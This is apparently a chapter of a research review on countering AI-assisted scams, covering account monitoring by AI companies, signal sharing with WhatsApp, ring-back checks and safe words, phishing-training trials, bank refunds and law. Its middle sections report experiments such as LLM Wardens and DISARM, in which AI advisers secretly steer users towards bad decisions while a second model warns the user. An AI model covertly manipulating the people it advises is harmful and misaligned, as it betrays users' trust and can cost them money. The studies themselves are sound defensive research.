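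Closing accounts automatically on the first alert would be a poor policy because it would punish novelists who write about con artists, salespeople who follow up persistently, and lonely people who talk to an AI companion every night. The text alone may not show that the companion's user knows it is an AI or that the novelist's letters are never sent. A company can instead respond to a weak signal with a step that is easy to reverse, such as asking about the customer's business or temporarily limiting bulk messages, and ban accounts only after a person has reviewed the case.

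### Accounts, business customers and cloned voices

A company gets more evidence from reviewing a user's whole account than from reviewing any single conversation. *Magnet* (2026) argues that checks on single sessions miss harm that a user spreads across many sessions, and that monitoring should track what a user has built up over time.

Suppose a company acts only when the detector flags at least 5 of an account's 30 conversations. If the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each honest conversation, independently of the others, about 1 honest account in 86,000 will reach five flags. A scam worker's account will almost certainly reach five if the detector flags its conversations 90% of the time.

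The calculation works for the novelist, who may produce one odd conversation among many ordinary ones, but not for a legitimate companionship app. All of the app's conversations are affectionate, so a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge hundreds. Account-level monitoring could therefore reduce false alarms for most customers but concentrate them on a few legitimate businesses.

For those businesses, knowing the customer helps more than reading more messages. An AI company can ask a business what its service does and compare the answer with how the business describes the service to users. Checking only that the business exists is much less useful. The studio behind the dating apps that used Claude was a real software business, but comparing its adverts with its use of Claude would have exposed it.

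Voice companies can similarly require the owner of a voice to record a fresh statement of consent before anyone clones it. These checks are valuable because listeners are poor at recognizing cloned voices. *RealityTest* cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time. Consent checks could protect against the impersonation of a chief financial officer or a grandchild whose voice the target knows, but they do little against a fake bank employee, whose voice the target has never heard.

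### What a lead from WhatsApp adds

OpenAI followed a lead from WhatsApp to the network around Poipet. It then banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, took steps to make it harder for the network to return, and passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

OpenAI doesn't describe the lead, but the two companies see different parts of a fraud. A messaging service can notice accounts that contact many strangers or that users report. An AI company can see a worker ask its model for a romantic reply and then a forged legal notice, without knowing who will receive them. Both observations together are much stronger evidence of fraud than either alone.

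A lead also eases the base-rate problem. If 1 in 10 of the accounts it points to is fraudulent, the same detector as in the earlier example is right in 91% of its alerts, up from 0.9%. A company can then have people review every alert.

Sharing signals is more useful if fraudsters reuse details such as phone numbers, web domains and email addresses, and many do. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) analysed 102,054 reports that Americans made to the Better Business Bureau and used such details to link over 30% of the incidents to wider campaigns. The largest campaign had 3,809 incidents and included all 18 of the study's types of scam, so a company that shared signals only about romance fraud would have missed much of it.

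These links do not prove that one offender is responsible, because callers can fake a number and separate groups may buy services from the same supplier. A shared phone number justifies investigating an account but is weak grounds for closing it.

### The privacy objection

A company that wants to detect a pattern of manipulation has to keep and examine conversations that may contain details of someone's finances, illnesses or love life. Adnan and colleagues add that providers can change their rules on keeping data, so their current promises may not last. The privacy risk extends to scam targets, who never agreed to the AI company's terms but whose messages the scammers paste in.

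If staff read every flagged conversation in the base-rate example, they would read 9,999 honest ones to find 90 frauds. Reducing false alarms would therefore protect users' privacy as well as save staff work.

Adnan and colleagues propose running the detector on open-weight models that users or organisations host themselves, so that conversations need not go to an AI company. This suits a tool for the target, who wants to know about fraud, but it doesn't solve the AI company's problem, because a fraudster has no reason to run a detector on himself.

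Companies can also reduce the intrusion by exchanging phone numbers, domains and payment addresses without exchanging conversations, and by deleting the records after a fixed time. Storing summaries instead of transcripts helps less, since a summary of someone's affair is still private. None of these measures fully answers the objection, and sharing also means that one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned from several services at once. Companies that share signals therefore need to check them independently before acting on them, and to pass on corrections when an appeal succeeds.

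### Offenders who go elsewhere

No company can monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation that targeted Japan's prime minister used locally run models, and offenders may use different models for different parts of their work. If a company closes an offender's account, the offender may just move that part of the work to a competitor's model.

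Fraud across several channels is even harder for AI companies to detect. In the invented bank fraud, one company's model could draft the text message, another company's software could produce the caller's voice, and a third company's could build the web page. The first company would see a routine security alert, the second a polite phone call, and the third a page with a case number on it. No company's records would show that all three supported the same story.

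Still, the insiders who told Gressel and colleagues about AI relied on ChatGPT even though alternatives existed. Commercial models are convenient, and a network that loses its accounts has to find a replacement and retrain its workers. It is unknown how much fraud the bans prevent, because OpenAI's reports on them don't measure what the networks did next. WhatsApp could help find out by comparing how often users reported a network's WhatsApp accounts before and after a ban, and how often they reported similar networks that kept their access.

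## Safeguards for targets, phone networks and banks

Safeguards for targets and banks can work whichever company's AI model a fraudster uses, because the target receives every message in the fraud and the target's bank handles the payment.

### Checks the sender cannot control

One sender can make any number of cues agree, so a check protects the target only if the sender cannot control its result. In the invented bank fraud, the target is protected by calling the number on the back of the bank card, because the call reaches the bank. Rechecking the case number on the web page gives no protection, because the fraudster built the page.

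A single independent check can outweigh all the earlier cues. The customer who treated the text, the call and the page as independent reached odds of 3 to 1 that the request was genuine. That customer now opens the bank's app, which shows whether the bank is on the phone to them. If the app always shows "no call" during a fake call, and shows it by mistake during 1% of genuine ones, a "no call" message cuts the odds to 0.03 to 1, or about a 3% probability that the request is genuine.

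| Check | Why the fraudster can't easily control it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ringing back on a known number | The target chooses the number | The target uses a number that the caller supplied |
| Family safe word | Only the family knows the word | The target forgets to ask, or accepts an excuse |
| A second person's approval | The second person is outside the conversation | The second person sees only the same fakes |
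| Call status in a banking app | The bank's own systems supply the answer | The customer doesn't look |

The evidence for these checks consists of cases, expert advice and usage figures, not trials that compared losses with and without them.

The standard advice is to ring back, and Which? tells people to verify claims through contact details they already trust. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a Californian mother whose caller claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying, followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. The fraud ended when she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. That call would have exposed the fraud in the first few minutes, but the caller had ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. People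 may need to decide in advance to ring back even if a caller forbids it.

Recognising a caller's voice is not a reliable way to confirm their identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were AI-generated. They mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025).

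A safe word avoids this problem because it tests what the caller knows rather than how they sound. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher quoted by Arshad, recommends that families agree on one. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, said her family chose code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. But the Californian mother heard only a brief outburst from her "daughter" and may have had no chance to ask for a word. Families therefore also need to agree that nobody pays until they have heard it.

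A second person's approval helps only if that person makes a separate check. A colleague who had joined the fake video conference at Arup would have seen the same convincing faces as the employee who paid. Asch's experiments suggest that a second person's doubts can help even without a check, but the evidence for this is weaker when people are under direct orders.

Some usage figures are available for the fourth check. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024) describes how the British bank Monzo linked its phone system to its app so that customers can see whether a member of staff is speaking to them. Monzo receives about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through this feature. Some of those customers would have hung up anyway, and the figure leaves out anyone who never opened the app. Credit Strategy's *How to spot a fake bank call in seconds* reports that most major British banking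 apps now have a similar feature, and that customers of other banks can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their bank.

All four checks establish who is calling, which can expose someone posing as a bank but not a romance-baiting scammer. A new partner may pass a video call and still recommend a fake trading platform, so it is more useful to check the platform, for example whether the financial regulator has authorised it.

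### Why trials of phishing training disagree

Employers mostly rely on training, which is meant to help people recognise a fraud without an independent check. The results of three large field studies appear to conflict on whether it works.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) tracked how more than 14,000 employees of one company responded to simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page, which they didn't have to read, whenever they fell for an email. This half went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the half who never saw the page. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so false confidence may partly explain the difference.

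In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Each person then received one test email.

| Group | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |
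| No training yet | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The study was large, but its untrained group was so small that the effect of training is uncertain. Allowing for chance, training could have lowered the click rate by up to about 2 percentage points or raised it by up to 3.5, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Training may also have helped with the most convincing emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. If the researchers distributed the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, so this finding needs another trial.

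*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group, who each received up to ten test emails over a year. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the study.

This study had no untrained group, and the emails changed from month to month. Failure rates for individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a somewhat easier selection in the autumn could have produced the whole improvement. Most people who fail one test apparently pass the rest, with or without training. Tóth and colleagues point out that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, but in Lain and colleagues' study, where half of the participants had no training page, 69% of the people who clicked on one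 email never clicked on another.

Tóth and colleagues suggest that their training worked because it was compulsory, while Lain and colleagues' was voluntary, but that doesn't explain why Rozema and Davis found no clear benefit from compulsory training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) points to a better explanation. The researchers sent three test emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks and found that a simple notice about possible consequences worked at least as well as training material. Few employees read the training material, and forcing the most susceptible employees to complete it made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that training helps by reminding people of the danger rather than by teaching them anything.

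If that is right, the three studies may not conflict. In the 15-month study, both halves received test emails, which could have acted as reminders, so the comparison measured only what the page added. Rozema and Davis sent each person one email, up to three months after the training, when the effect of any reminder could have worn off. Tóth and colleagues tested people nearly every month and measured the combined effect of reminders, courses and everything else that changed during the year. Bullée's small phone experiment also suggested that the effect of a warning may fade within two weeks.

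Two other measures in the 15-month study had clearer benefits. Employees who saw a short warning above the test emails performed 998 dangerous actions, while those who saw none performed 2,994. A more detailed warning did not work significantly better. But the company already knew which emails were tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well warnings work when software has to detect suspicious emails.

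The second measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 68% of reported emails were phishing. After automatic sorting, staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day. One suspicious employee can therefore protect colleagues who would have believed the message, provided the company acts quickly. None of these trials tested calls or combinations of channels. To cover those, a company would need an equally simple way to report a call.

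### AI that warns the target

Software could also warn the target during the conversation, when they most need it. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a second AI model, the "warden", that reads a conversation and privately advises the user but cannot block anything.

Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to share, which business strategy to present and which fund to choose. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task but by only 19 points in the hiring task, and the hiring difference could be due to chance.

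The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 points. Some of this suspicion did little harm. For example, users who refused an honest adviser access to a folder often offered to upload the specific file it needed.

The harm from false alarms depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the advisers in the experiment were manipulative, but suppose that only 1% of those in everyday use are. In 10,000 conversations, the warden would then prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would prevent more bad decisions than it spoiled good ones only if over a fifth of conversations were manipulative. A simple count is not the right test for fraud, because losing one's savings is far worse than choosing a slightly worse fund. But the calculation suggests using a warden selectively, perhaps when a stranger first mentions money.

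The warden does not need to be as capable as the manipulator. In simulated conversations, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. The researchers warn that individual simulated targets predicted human decisions poorly, but the human experiment also used a warden weaker than the manipulator.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed warning. Their interface labels manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words and explains the tactic and likely motive. All 488 participants asked an AI with a harmful hidden aim for advice. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale without the interface, and 3.3 points with it.

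The interface got its information about which tactic was in use from the manipulative AI itself, an advantage no real target would have. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but not that anyone can produce them. It had no honest adviser, so it did not measure how much false warnings would damage trust. Participants also saw a general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may account for part of the effect.

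Even with the labels, people showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the deception, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less.

People can instead be prepared before they meet a persuasive AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people, who either watched a video on the history of AI or played through a tutorial in the role of a model in training. They then met an AI playing a charity fundraiser, a version of OpenAI's MakeMePay con artist or a hotel-booking assistant. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of people would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after the tutorial.

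That estimate is uncertain (p = 0.045), and it combines all three situations. Some of the reduction came from people declining to give to a real charity, which is a drawback if the appeal was honest. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the tutorial did not clearly reduce trust more than the video did.

Each of these tools dealt with a single text conversation. A warden would need access to the user's texts, calls and web browsing to notice that a text, a call and a web page came from one fraudster, and that access would expose a great deal of private information. Running the warden on the user's phone would reduce this privacy problem.

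### Proving where a call or message came from

Phone networks and email services can remove some false cues before the target has to judge them. Email systems already check whether a message came from a server that the sender's domain has authorised. Many American phone companies attach a digital signature to calls to show whether the caller has the right to use the number. Both methods make it harder to imitate a bank's real address or number, but they don't show that the sender or caller is honest. A fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can still pass the email check.

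Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* describes a newer phone feature that uses a bank's own app to check calls that appear to come from the bank. If the bank cannot confirm the call, the phone hangs up, according to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*. The customer does not have to decide anything, whereas Monzo's feature works only if a worried customer remembers to look. The phone check cannot help when the caller uses a number that has no link to the bank.

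*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a similar check for friends and relatives. When a call seems to come from a saved contact, the phone looks for a confirmation signal from that person's device. If none arrives, it contacts the device directly and warns the user if that device is not on a call. The check is independent in the sense above because a fraudster who clones a relative's voice and fakes their number still does not control their phone. Both people must use Google's phone app, and Google has published no figures on how much fraud the feature prevents.

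In 2022 Singapore let organisations register the names that appear as the sender of their text messages, and from January 2023 it required them to. Its telecoms regulator reported that scams by text message fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But a wave of texts impersonating one bank had made the late 2021 figure unusually high, and banks had also stopped putting links in their texts, so the register probably caused only part of the fall. It evidently did not stop fraudsters from using other channels, since total reported scam losses in Singapore rose from about S$661 million in 2022 to S$1.1 billion in 2024.

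### Delaying and checking the payment

A bank can still stop a fraud even if the target has believed every message. Delaying a payment gives the target time to calm down or speak to someone, and the bank time to investigate. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days. Singapore's banks impose a 12-hour wait on high-risk activities after a new security token is set up, which protects customers whose login details have been stolen.

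Much shorter delays may also help. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning for people who open a banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number. They can hang up at once but must wait 30 seconds to continue. Google says the British pilot helped thousands of people end such calls, but the pilot had no comparison group. Callers have coached victims past bank warnings, so a fraudster can also use a short pause to reassure the target. Keeping someone persuaded for several days is harder, but a delay that long also holds up honest payments, such as a house deposit.

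Payee-name checks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. They catch a payment that the customer believes is going to the bank but is going to a stranger's account. They are less useful when the target expects to pay a stranger, as in a romance scam, or when the caller has prepared an explanation for the mismatch. A match confirms who holds the account but doesn't show whether the payment is wise.

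Cavaglieri's *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools* describes optional controls that customers can place on larger transfers and withdrawals from savings. Customers can set these controls in advance, while they are calm, but people who expect to be defrauded are probably not the ones who most need protection.

### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving companies share the cost, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains. The receiving bank therefore has a financial reason to check whether its accounts are collecting stolen money, which the victim could never do.

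The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the policy for the Payment Systems Regulator, which created it. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* estimates that the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, or about £2,100 per scam. Firms that had the most fraud beforehand improved the most. The cost of refunds may have changed their behaviour, but firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without any new policy. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the reimbursement duty was a significant reason for banks' stronger controls, but not the only one.

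Industry figures seem to contradict this, since losses from transfers that victims made themselves rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Both results could be true, because the evaluation estimates what losses would have been without the policy, and the industry total probably includes payments the policy doesn't cover. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the policy, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. If criminals took part of the £73 million saving by another route, that figure overstates the benefit to the public.

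Refund rates differ because they measure different things. Firms refund 97% of claims that the policy covers but only 65% of all claims, up from 54%. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of covered losses in the first year.

The independent review of the UK's reimbursement policy found no evidence that expecting a refund makes customers careless on a significant scale, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Few targets know whether the rules would cover them, and a refund months later does not undo the fear the scam caused.

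UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay the refunds, argues that refunds are not stopping the fraud and that social media companies should have stronger duties to prevent it. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but the argument has some merit. A platform can prevent the first contact by blocking a fraudulent advert, while the bank usually becomes involved only when the victim pays.

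Since December 2024, a framework in Singapore has required banks and telecoms companies to compensate victims of certain phishing scams if the companies failed in specified duties. The framework does not cover payments that victims made themselves, so it would not help the customer in the invented bank fraud, who moved the money on the caller's instructions. Australia passed a law in 2025 that provides for anti-scam duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms.

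Australia's reported scam losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2.0 billion in 2024, without a British-style refund duty. During that time, Australia set up a national anti-scam centre, and banks and phone companies strengthened their controls. The fall is encouraging, but nobody can tell from national totals which measure caused it.

### What the law adds

Fraud was a crime long before AI, so laws about AI matter mainly where they reach companies or make particular methods easier to punish.

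Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

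An AI that talks people out of their savings fits this description closely, but a criminal network in another country is unlikely to pay an EU fine. The ban is more likely to deter a legitimate business, such as a companionship app that deceives its users into spending more. It is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that a fraudster misuses, because the developer did not design it to manipulate anyone.

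In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers generally need a person's consent before using one, and people who receive illegal calls can sue. However, the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of that law. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has made it easier for that agency to recover money from people who impersonate businesses or government bodies.

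These rules apply most easily to an identifiable company that makes many calls. They offer little protection to the target of a single cloned-voice call from abroad. That person depends on the phone network to reject the call, the bank to hold the payment, or a relative to answer the phone.
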